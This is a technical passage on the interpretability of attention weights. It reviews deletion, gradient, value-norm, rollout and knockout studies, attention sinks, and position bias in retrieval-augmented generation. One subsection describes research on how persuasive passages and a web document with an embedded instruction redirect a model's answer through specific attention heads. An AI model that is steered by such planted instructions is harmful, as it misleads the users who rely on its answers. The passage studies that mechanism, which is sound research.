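If attention weights rank the parts of a text by importance, removing the parts with the highest weights should change the output most. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently of Jain and Wallace and at about the same time. They set chosen weights to zero, first one at a time and then in growing sets, rather than replacing all of a text's weights.

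### Removing one item at the attention layer

Serrano and Smith's models sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. The main model had two stages of attention, first over the words of each sentence, to form one vector per sentence, and then over the sentences. Serrano and Smith changed only the final stage, where an item was a sentence. In their "flat" models, which had a single stage, an item was a word.

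They set the item's weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and reran only the output layer. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training.

The vectors of the remaining items stay the same, so the formula given earlier for the averaging encoder holds here for every encoder. An item with a large weight therefore has little effect if the score it would produce alone is close to the whole text's score.

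Serrano and Smith deleted the item with the highest weight and, separately, another item chosen at random, and measured how much each deletion changed the model's output, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Deleting the item with the highest weight nearly always had the larger effect, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were close. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often almost equal. The table shows how often the model's decision changed.

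| Dataset | Average number of sentences | Only the top item changes the decision | Neither item changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 8.7% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 12.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 7.6% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.9% | 87.7% |

In the remaining 1.7% to 5.3% of texts, deleting the random item changed the decision, whether or not deleting the top item did too. The top item therefore mattered more than a random one, but deleting it seldom changed the decision, perhaps partly because several sentences carry the same signal. For example, a question about sport can mention sport three times, and any one mention is enough to classify it.

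### How many items must go before the decision changes

To test the rest of the ranking, Serrano and Smith removed items from the top down until the model's decision changed. A better ranking should require fewer removals. They couldn't search every possible set of items for the smallest one that would change the decision, so they compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight.

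A made-up three-sentence review shows how the rankings can differ. The model classifies the review as positive if the weighted average of the scores is above zero.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Score alone | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.30 |

The review scores 0.45. Deleting sentences in order of attention weight removes sentence 1 first, which raises the review's score to 0.60, so sentence 2 must also be deleted before the decision changes. In this simple model, a sentence's gradient is proportional to its score alone, so ranking by the gradient, or by the product of gradient and attention weight, puts sentence 2 first. Deleting that sentence lowers the review's score to −0.21, which is enough to change the decision.

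In the experiments, ranking items by attention often did better than a random order but clearly worse than ranking them by gradients. For each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the decision after fewer deletions in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. For ten of these models, it did so in more than half of the texts. Ranking by the product of the two often did slightly better still.

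When only one item was removed, the item with the highest gradient changed the decision less often than the item with the highest attention weight in 14 of the 24 models. The item with the highest product changed it more often than the item with the highest attention weight in all 24. Bibal and colleagues summarise the study as showing that removing what attention ranks as important changes the decision less often than removing what gradients rank as important, which fits the results for larger sets of items. Attention was therefore a reasonable guide to the most important item but a poor guide to which other items mattered.

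The comparison is also a little unfair to attention. The gradient ranking depends on which class won, whereas an attention weight has no sign. Sentence 3 in the example has a weight of 0.2 although it counts against the decision, so removing it can't reverse that decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a high weight might mark influence on some other class. In the bridge example, attention to passage C could likewise reflect influence on the competing answer "1941".

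Changing a flat model's decision often required removing a large fraction of several hundred words. Removing far fewer words was enough when the encoder combined each word only with its neighbours, and fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. These results support Jain and Wallace's suspicion that recurrent encoders spread information from a few words across many positions.

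### Reading one text in the light of another

All of those models classified a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that attention has a different function when a model reads one text in relation to another, as in question answering. They trained some models with equal attention weights throughout, and trained others normally and then shuffled their attention weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

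| Task | Normal attention | Equal weights throughout | Weights shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 90.7 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | 66.2 | 58.9 |
| SNLI (inference between sentences) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| CNN question answering | 63.4 | 32.6 | 8.6 |
| bAbI questions with one supporting fact | 96.1 | 51.7 | 28.3 |
| Multi30k translation | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.6 |

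The paper reports an average relative loss from equal weights of 0.1% for single texts, 49.5% for pairs of texts and 51.2% for translation. Its own results put the single-text loss at about 0.6%, still far below the other two.

Vashishth and colleagues base their explanation on how the model computes each weight. When the input is a single text, the score behind each word's weight depends only on that word's hidden state and on parameters fixed after training. They compare this to a gate, a component that controls how much of a signal passes through, and conclude that such weights don't reflect the model's reasoning. When there are two texts, the weights on one also depend on the other, so the same word can get a high weight for one question and a low weight for the next.

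The comparison with a gate doesn't justify that conclusion, because a gate that blocks a word also keeps the model from using it. The large losses also have a simpler explanation. In these models for pairs of texts, the output layer receives only a weighted sum of one text's hidden states, so the other text can affect the output only through the weights. Making the weights equal removes that effect, and accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This shows that the model needs its weights to use the other text, but not that its answer depended on the word with the highest weight.

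Their repetition of Serrano and Smith's test is more relevant. They compared the effect of zeroing the highest weight with the effect of zeroing a random one. The difference was small in tasks with a single text, even when the two weights differed considerably, but substantial in translation and in tasks with pairs of texts.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, they said yes for 84% of the IMDB samples and 98.5% of the bAbI samples. After shuffling, the predictions were still correct for 84% of the IMDB samples but only 24% of the bAbI samples. The human judgements measure plausibility, which can be a poor guide to faithfulness. *ICE* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.016 to 0.033 between plausibility and faithfulness for attention in three language models.

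A RAG system resembles the tasks with two texts, but the distinction between tasks matters less when the model is a transformer. Vashishth and colleagues note that a transformer always computes a token's attention weights in relation to another token, so the comparison with a gate fails even for a single text. When they shuffled the weights in BERT, an early transformer, and in a translation transformer, performance dropped substantially on all three types of task. Attention is the only way information moves between positions, so shuffling the weights would probably hurt any transformer, whether or not its heatmap pointed to the right passage.

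### The case for input-attribution methods

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why anyone should use attention to find out which input words mattered most to a prediction. They observe that most people in the debate want to know this, and that the person asking is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input-attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, are designed to answer that question.

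One such method is gradient × input. If x_i is the input vector of token i and f(x) is the model's score for the answer, the token's importance is

∇_{x_i} f(x) · x_i

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a token, and multiplying it by the token's vector gives an estimate of how much the token contributed. But when a model is very confident, the gradient can be close to zero even for a decisive word. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank one and the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the words. Occlusion erases a token and measures the change in the output, much as the leave-one-passage-out effect does for a passage.

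These methods generally follow the whole computation from the input words to the output. An attention weight describes only one point in that computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network, so saving computation is not a strong reason to use attention instead. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could just use the gradients. They write that, given this goal and this user, "it is impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention as explanation".

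Their argument shows that attention is the wrong tool by design, but not that the alternatives are accurate. They concede that some saliency methods have produced unreliable results and that a list of scores for single tokens can't fully explain a model that combines them. They also warn that erasing words can produce text unlike anything in training, so the probability may drop because the input is strange. Neely and colleagues found that newer attribution methods can also disagree with one another.

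Bibal and colleagues reply that the model learns attention anyway, so it would be convenient if the weights also explained the output, and that the debate has led researchers to build models with more faithful attention. Neither reply gives a reason to trust an existing heatmap. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a better one. They accept the effect of removal as the standard and use attention to predict it with little computation. They don't assume that the raw weights measure this effect, and they note that earlier attention-based methods were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

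This reply leaves Bastings and Filippova's goal unchallenged and turns the dispute into a measurable question about accuracy and computation. With only three passages, removal is quick enough that there is little reason to use an estimate instead, but a good estimate could be useful for thousands of answers with long contexts.

### Zeroing a weight and removing the text

Serrano and Smith erased items at the attention layer to separate that layer's effects from the encoder's. They were testing whether attention identifies the vectors that the output layer depends on, which they describe as a lower standard than identifying the important words. The text of a removed item could still influence the output through the other vectors. There are several ways to cut off passage B in a transformer, but most leave some route by which it can still affect the answer.

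| Intervention | How the date in B can still reach the answer |
|---|---|
| Zero one weight in one head | Through other heads, layers and tokens |
| Zero all attention from the answer's positions to B | Through later tokens, such as the question's, that took in the date |
| Block all later tokens from attending to B, in every head and layer | No route remains |
| Delete B from the input | No route remains, but the later text moves |

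*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) shows how much the indirect routes can matter. The experiment blocked attention from the surrounding context to an entity's tokens (such as those of a name) but left every other route open, so later positions could still attend to the entity directly. With two of the prompt templates, the model often failed to copy the entity, and the late layers' attention to it fell sharply. Without the block, the context tokens evidently store information in their keys and values that helps the late layers find the entity. A heatmap of the late layers would highlight the entity but would not show this contribution from the context tokens.

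Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared the two interventions in four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to find which earlier steps in a written solution to a maths problem each later step depended on. One method deleted each earlier step from the text. The other zeroed the attention to that step in a single layer and estimated the output with a short network in place of the remaining layers. To score each method, they deleted the steps it ranked highest and measured the fall in the later step's log-probability. Deletion scored between 139 and 231, and zeroing scored between 58 and 107, even with the best layer for each model.

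That test favours deletion because the score comes from deleting text, and the short network probably accounts for some of the gap. But someone who wants to know what would happen without a passage needs exactly that score, so a method that takes less compute should have to predict it.

The result can also depend on how the text is removed. *ICE* reports how often the tokens that attention ranked highest passed a faithfulness test on which a random choice would score about 50%. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, they passed 86.4% of the time when the test deleted them and 42.6% when it replaced them with other text. For a Qwen model on the same data, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. Testing only deletion could therefore make attention look much more faithful than it is.

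Grimsley and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2020. They argued that attention weights can't give a causal explanation, because nobody can change them while holding everything else in the network constant. Bastings and Filippova discuss this objection, as do Bibal and colleagues. It is a good reason not to treat a single weight as an isolated cause, but a developer can still make a causal claim about a passage by removing it and letting everything that depends on it change.

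### From one attention layer to a large transformer

Part of Serrano and Smith's result does carry over to transformers, because each attention head also computes a weighted sum. If a token's value vector equals the head's output, setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others leaves that output unchanged, even if the weight was 0.5. The size of a weight therefore can't establish its effect in a large model either.

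The measured rates may not hold for transformers. Serrano and Smith used additive attention, tested only the final attention layer, and warned that other forms of attention might behave differently. In their classifiers, the output layer received only the weighted sum. A transformer adds each layer's attention output to a vector that already holds information, and it has many layers and heads, so one weight may matter less. A score that combines many weights over a whole passage might still predict the effect of removing that passage, and experiments on single weights can't rule this out.

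Counting changed decisions also works less well for generated text. A changed decision is substantial when there are five or ten classes, but Serrano and Smith point out that almost anything might change a language model's output. If zeroing a weight turns "The bridge opened in 1932" into "It opened in 1932", that counts as a change even though the answer is the same.

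## Why a large weight can carry little information

Attention weights give the exact proportions in which a head mixes value vectors. How much information the answer gets from a token also depends on how long its value vector is, what earlier layers have put into it, and what later layers do with the result. Many people who draw attention heatmaps nonetheless treat a weight as an amount of information. For example, *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which uses attention to guide the training of reasoning models, states that a weight "directly quantifies the proportion of information token i retrieves from token j".

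### The length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the update that one head makes to token i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x_j is the vector of token j as it enters the layer, W_V and b_V turn it into a value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the matrix that the layer applies to the heads' outputs. f(x_j) is what token j would add if it received all the attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues measure token j's contribution as the length of the weighted vector, α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖.

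Suppose one head in the bridge example gives the first token of the input a weight of 0.70 and the date in passage B a weight of 0.05. If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.05 and 2.0, respectively, multiplying weight by length gives contributions of 0.035 and 0.10. The first token has 14 times the weight of the date, but the date contributes almost three times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, using 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times their average. The biggest mismatch between weight and length involved the separator token that marks the end of each paragraph. It received very large weights, but the heads that gave it the most weight tended to give it the shortest vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. The short vectors support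 a suggestion Clark and colleagues made in 2019, that a BERT head attends to the separator as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, when no other token is useful.

BERT also shortened the vectors of common words. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, compared with 0.06 with its attention weight. A heatmap of weights therefore overstates what words like "the" contribute.

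For whole passages, much of this difference averages out, because every passage contains both common and rare words. The remaining difference could still reverse a close ranking. If the vectors in passage A had 0.78 times the average length and those in passage B had 1.22 times, A's summed weight of 0.12 would become a contribution of about 0.094, and B's summed weight of 0.09 would become about 0.110, which puts B first.

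Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a vector can be long without affecting the choice between "1932" and "1941".

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that when the input has more tokens than a value vector has numbers, different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. Suppose the value vectors in the bridge example have 128 numbers each. A change to the weights of the 460 passage tokens does not change the head's output if it satisfies 128 equations, one for each number, and one more that keeps the total weight the same. That leaves at least 331 independent ways to change the weights. Jain and Wallace had to search for such alternatives, but for one head and a long input, this calculation is enough to prove that they exist.

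Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that can't affect the output. Their conclusion that attention distributions are "not directly interpretable" goes further than the proof. The head's queries and keys might never produce the alternative weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too.

### Attention sinks

The first token in the example is an attention sink. A head's weights have to add up to 1 even if nothing in the text is useful to it, and a sink absorbs the weight it doesn't need elsewhere. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows why this has little effect. The length of a head's output can't exceed the weighted average of the lengths of the value vectors:

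‖output_i‖ ≤ Σ_j α_ij ‖v_j‖

If most of the weight is on tokens with very short value vectors, the layer's attention output is also short, and adding it barely changes the current token's vector.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how a token becomes a sink. A few numbers in its vector grow extremely large, sometimes into the thousands. Before each attention stage, the model rescales every vector to a standard size. Because the few large numbers dominate the token's vector, rescaling shrinks all the others towards zero, leaving nearly the same vector whatever the token was. In some heads, the key computed from this vector matches other tokens' queries better than ordinary keys do, so the sink receives a large weight regardless of the text's content.

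The value vectors of sinks are short in current models too. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one in the same head, in five open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30. The paper summarises this as 3 to 10 times shorter, although a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times shorter.

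Leaving out the first token doesn't always solve the problem. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found other sinks in some models. In DeepSeek-14B, two tokens from the chat template (the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation) behaved like ordinary tokens until layer 22 and like the first token after that. If a token inside a passage became a sink, it would raise the passage's attention score for every question. Subtracting "N/A" scores, as Chen and colleagues do, should remove part of this error.

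However, a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions, as *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Even a sink with a short value vector can matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process several kinds of media, describes the sink's contribution as a bias shared by all tokens and reports that turning the heads' outputs further toward this bias improved performance.

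*BOS Summary* (2026) cites research arguing that sinks hold global information about the input. In an ordinary text generator, a sink at the first token can't hold information from the passages, because they come after that token. A sink that comes after the passages could hold information from them.

### What a position holds after several layers

Multiplying weights by vector lengths shows which positions contributed to a head's output, but those positions may hold information from elsewhere in the text. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to trace the vectors inside a transformer back to the input tokens and found that attention strongly mixes information from the surrounding text into each vector. They could still usually identify the original token by applying a learned linear mapping to its vector and finding the nearest match. The vector at the word "opened" can therefore contain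 the date and still be identifiable as "opened".

Mixing information between passages distorts a passage attention score, but mixing within a passage doesn't. A heatmap of the later layers may attribute a date from passage B to passage C, but never to passage A, because A comes before B. If the date only moves to another word in B, such as "opened", attention to that word still counts towards B.

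### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for mixing by following the weights back through the layers to the input. They average each layer's weights over its heads to get a matrix W_l, and assume that half of the information in a token's updated vector comes from attention and half from its existing vector:

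A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

I is the identity matrix, which represents each token's link to itself. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

R = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A_1

Each entry R_ij is a sum over all paths from input token j to position i, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

A model with two layers and three tokens shows the effect. The tokens are the date in passage B, a word in passage C and the final token, whose vector is used to predict the answer. In layer 1, the word in C attends to the date with a weight of 0.9, and the final token attends to each of the other two with a weight of 0.1. In layer 2, the final token puts a weight of 0.1 on the date's position and 0.6 on the position in C. In both layers, each token puts its remaining weight on itself.

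The last layer's raw weights favour C over B by six to one. Rollout halves all the weights between different tokens and finds three paths to the date:

- 0.05 by attending to it in layer 2
- 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.0325 by attending to it in layer 1
- 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 through the word in C

The total is about 0.22, while C's own word gets 0.20. B now ranks slightly ahead, because rollout traces some of the attention to C back to the date.

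Attention flow uses the same adjusted weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. It calculates the largest flow that could pass between the final position and each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flows in the example are 0.40 for the date and 0.35 for the word in C.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a symbol for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the average rank correlations of the final layer's scores with this measure and with gradients.

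| Score at the final layer | Correlation with replacing words | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Attention rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow were both clearly better than the final layer's raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where the tokens have not yet mixed, had a correlation of 0.69 with the effect of replacing words. For DistilBERT on film reviews, the final layer's correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

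Rollout also leaves out much of the computation, including value vectors and feed-forward stages, and it assumes that attention and the existing vector contribute equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats its results as describing how attention propagates, not how the model's internal vectors change.

Attention sinks, tokens that receive large weights but contribute very little, may be the biggest problem for RAG. If every token gave the first token a weight of 0.70 in each of 32 layers, rollout would move 35% of the remaining share to that token at every layer, leaving only about one millionth (0.65³²) for the rest of the input.

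Abnar and Zuidema used a model that could attend in both directions. They warn that in a text generator both methods favour early tokens, and that the weights need adjusting for how much text each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a text generator, apparently without that adjustment. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1. The paper's own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output, scored 73.7.

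Neither correction takes the answer into account. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates contributions regardless of which class scores highest. In the bridge example, rollout would give the same map for the model's answer, "1932", as for the alternative, "1941". Flow also requires a lot of computation, which by Abnar and Zuidema's formulas grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

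### Routes through the question

The indirect route through later tokens, such as the question's, can matter more than the direct one. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They took multiple-choice questions that one image could answer and added five irrelevant images as distractors. In 2,323 cases, the model answered correctly with the relevant image alone but failed once the distractors were added. They used attention knockout in layers 9 to 17 to find how the distractors caused these errors, and applied the same knockouts to 4,118 questions that the model answered correctly in both conditions.

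| Attention blocked in layers 9–17 | Broken answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| From all other tokens to the distractors | 56% | 5% |
| From text tokens to the distractors | 47% | 5% |
| From the answer's position to the distractors | 3% | 2% |
| From each image to earlier input | 10% | 57% |

Blocking the direct route from the irrelevant images to the answer's position corrected almost no answers, while blocking the route from the images to the text tokens corrected most of the answers that blocking all connections could. The full block also corrected 92% of the answers that the text block corrected. The irrelevant images evidently altered the vectors of the text tokens, and information from those vectors then reached the answer's position. Attention from the answer's position to the question peaked at layer 14, in the middle of the blocked range.

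The question's tokens gave 10% to 15% of their attention to images, and with five distractors most of that went to the irrelevant ones. A heatmap drawn from the answer's position would not have shown this, because that position gave more than 90% of its attention to text. Adding the distractors raised its attention to images only from 3.6% to 5.1%, averaged over the layers.

The distractors here are images, so the percentages may not apply to text passages. The experiment also traced only harmful influence. Huynh and colleagues cite Kaduri and colleagues (2025), who found that the question's tokens stored a general impression of an image, but the model took fine details directly from the image. A date in a passage may be more like a fine detail, in which case the direct route would matter more in RAG than it did here.

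*DSAS* (2025) examines both routes in question answering over several documents. It calculates one score for the attention each paragraph receives from the question and another for the attention it receives from the final position. But both scores come from attention weights, so they can't show which route the answer depended on.

### How a persuasive passage redirects attention

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found an indirect route in text by changing the model's internal computations. They asked four models (4 to 12 billion parameters) factual questions with four answer options, and put either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a particular wrong answer before the options. In cases where the passage changed the answer, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the neutral run.

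In Llama-3-8B, replacing the output of a single head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the next most influential head. Copying only the first head's attention weights from the neutral run, without changing its value vectors, still raised the probability by 42 points. This head attends to one of the answer options and copies it, so its attention weights are a good guide to what it does. But they don't show which passage led the model to choose that option.

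The passage had its effect earlier, when heads in lower layers attended to it and changed the vectors of the option tokens. This made the head in layer 17 attend to the wrong option. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the name of the wrong answer from the passage. For example, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They ran the model on the edited passage, took the outputs of eight lower heads at the option tokens, and inserted them into the run with the original passage. The probability of the correct answer rose by 26 to 60 points, depending on the model. When they replaced outputs in the lower layers in this way but held the later heads' attention fixed, the effect was much smaller.

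The same kind of head appeared in a task closer to RAG, where the models chose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an instruction to prefer it. But both tasks offered fixed options, and the detailed analysis covered only cases where the manipulation succeeded and the model clearly preferred its answer. Sun and colleagues leave open whether models use the same mechanism when writing freely. The bridge question has no list of options, so any similar route would have to go through other text, such as the question.

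### Heads that attend to a passage without changing the answer

Sun and colleagues measured attention and causal effect separately when selecting the lower heads. A head qualified only if the option tokens gave at least 10% of their attention to the passage and replacing the head's output changed the probability of the correct answer by at least one percentage point. A head that met only the first condition would look bright in a heatmap but have little measurable effect by itself. These measurements can identify such heads, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

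A head could have high influence without attending mainly to the passage. In the selected heads, 39.7% of the attention from the wrong answer's tokens went to the passage, as did 22.2% of the attention from the tokens at the ends of the options. The rest went to the options, the instructions and the chat template. Replacing a head's output also replaced whatever information it had taken from those places, so the measured effect can't be attributed to the passage alone.

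*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) draws a similar distinction in models that process images. It ranks heads by how strongly they attend to the relevant image and, separately, by how much recoverable information they add to the model's vectors. The top 100 heads in the two rankings had only 35 to 47 in common.

Even a large contribution to the correct answer's score may not matter. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studied questions whose answer depended on one relevant piece of text in a long input. Some attention heads added strongly to the correct answer's score but drew mainly on other parts of the input. Replacing their outputs with average values left answer quality close to normal. Replacing the outputs of heads that drew on the relevant text made the answers much worse, and in most models replacing 50 such heads was enough to bring the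 answer-quality score close to zero.

A head may carry useful information even if changing it has no measurable effect, because other parts of the model can compensate. Sun and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this. In the bridge example, two heads might both extract the date from passage B. Switching off either one would then change little, whereas removing the passage would take the date away from both.

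## Position in the context, attention and use

Moving a passage within the input can change both how much attention it receives and how much the model uses it, but the two changes need not match. If an attention heatmap is brightest over the first passage, the model may have used that passage, or it may just tend to give more attention to the beginning of its input.

### Accuracy, attention and removal as a passage moves

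A researcher who moves a passage to different positions in the context can measure accuracy, the passage attention score and the leave-one-passage-out effect at each one. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly with the relevant passage in a given position, so estimating it takes many questions. The other two can be measured on a single question.

In the bridge example, suppose that moving passage B from the middle to the front doubles the average attention weight on its tokens and raises the probability of "1932" from 0.80 to 0.90. Without B, the input is A and C in both cases, and the probability is 0.05. B's leave-one-passage-out effect therefore rises only from 2.77 to 2.89. Someone who compared the two attention heatmaps would greatly overestimate the change in reliance.

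If the other passages keep their order, removing B always leaves the same text, wherever B stood. For a fixed answer R, the change in B's effect between positions k and l is therefore just the change in the answer's log-probability:

effect(B at k) − effect(B at l) = log p(R | Q, C_k) − log p(R | Q, C_l)

Here C_k is the context with B at position k. Experiments that move the relevant passage and record only accuracy therefore give some evidence about reliance, but they miss any change too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one. The comparison also has to measure B's effect on the same answer at every position. If the model answers "1941" when B is in a bad position, the ordinary leave-one-passage-out effect is measured on "1941", and B's effect would probably be negative.

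### The U-shaped accuracy curve of 2023

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Lost in the Middle*. For each of 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, they gave the model one Wikipedia passage that contained the answer and 9, 19 or 29 distractors. The distractors were the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 20 passages in total, with no passages, and with only the passage containing the answer.

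| Model | No passages | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Relevant passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve. It was 22 points lower at the tenth position than at the first, and partly recovered at the end. The other models fit this curve less well. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about four points, and LongChat did no better at the end than in the middle. The pattern held in several checks, such as when Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors or replaced them with random Wikipedia passages, which made the questions easier. GPT-4, tested on 500 questions, was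 more accurate but had the same kind of curve.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the relevant passage was tenth of 20 than when it was given no passages at all. The run without passages also lacked the 19 distractors, which can mislead a model by themselves, so the result doesn't prove that the model ignored the relevant passage. Measuring reliance on that passage requires removing it and keeping the distractors.

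*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) included the run without the relevant passage, using 800 questions from the ten-passage version of the same experiment. Pythia-2.8B, a small transformer, answered 9.1% of them correctly from the nine distractors and 64.0% from the relevant passage alone. With all ten passages, its accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher when the relevant passage came first than when it was in the middle, and 7.5 points higher when it came last. Accuracy without the relevant passage is the same wherever that passage had been, so removing it from the start or the end would lower accuracy by 5.2 or 7.5 points more, on average, than removing it from the middle.

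Behera and colleagues also tested two Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text instead of using attention. These models were 7.7 and 10.5 points more accurate with the passage at the end of the context than in the middle, but placing it at the start gave no advantage. Position can therefore affect how well a model uses a passage even when the model has no attention weights.

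### How much of the pattern newer models still have

The largest recent models show much less position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed one relevant passage among 19 others and compared five positions, with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's gap may be mostly noise, since it amounts to only about ten questions and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five positions. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 9.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Most of the curves still had a slight U shape. Two DeepSeek models had flatter curves when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

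The test was easier than the one in 2023 because Li and colleagues chose the distractors at random. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the older models had U-shaped curves with random distractors too. A flat accuracy curve also doesn't prove that a model uses a passage equally well at every position, because a large model may be able to answer many of the questions without the passage.

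Smaller models still have a clear positional bias. Behera and colleagues found that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were 4.1 to 7.6 points more accurate with the relevant passage at the start than in the middle. But the bias depends on the prompt and the input length. On 200 questions, changing the prompt template reduced a transformer's advantage at the start from 7.0 points to 0.5. *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with information near the end, and that in long inputs they often did better with information in the middle than at the start.

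In real RAG systems, the bias may matter less than these controlled tests suggest. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found that for over 60% of queries, the top ten search results included at least one highly distracting passage. A good position increases the influence of that passage as much as it does a relevant one's, so the overall effect on accuracy was marginal. Ordering passages to exploit the bias worked no better than shuffling them. These results are averages, so position could still decide a particular answer.

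*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses "attention" to describe regression weights that estimate how much a model's output depends on each passage position. These are closer to a measure of use than to attention weights. The paper reports that the regression weights are higher for early and late passages in Mistral and more evenly spread in Qwen.

### Attention as relevance plus position

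In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) examined attention weights to find the cause of the U-shaped accuracy curve. They gave Vicuna-7B 20 passages per question and studied the questions it got wrong when the relevant passage was tenth. For each passage, they took the attention weights from the position that predicts the first answer token and averaged them over the passage's tokens and all layers and heads.

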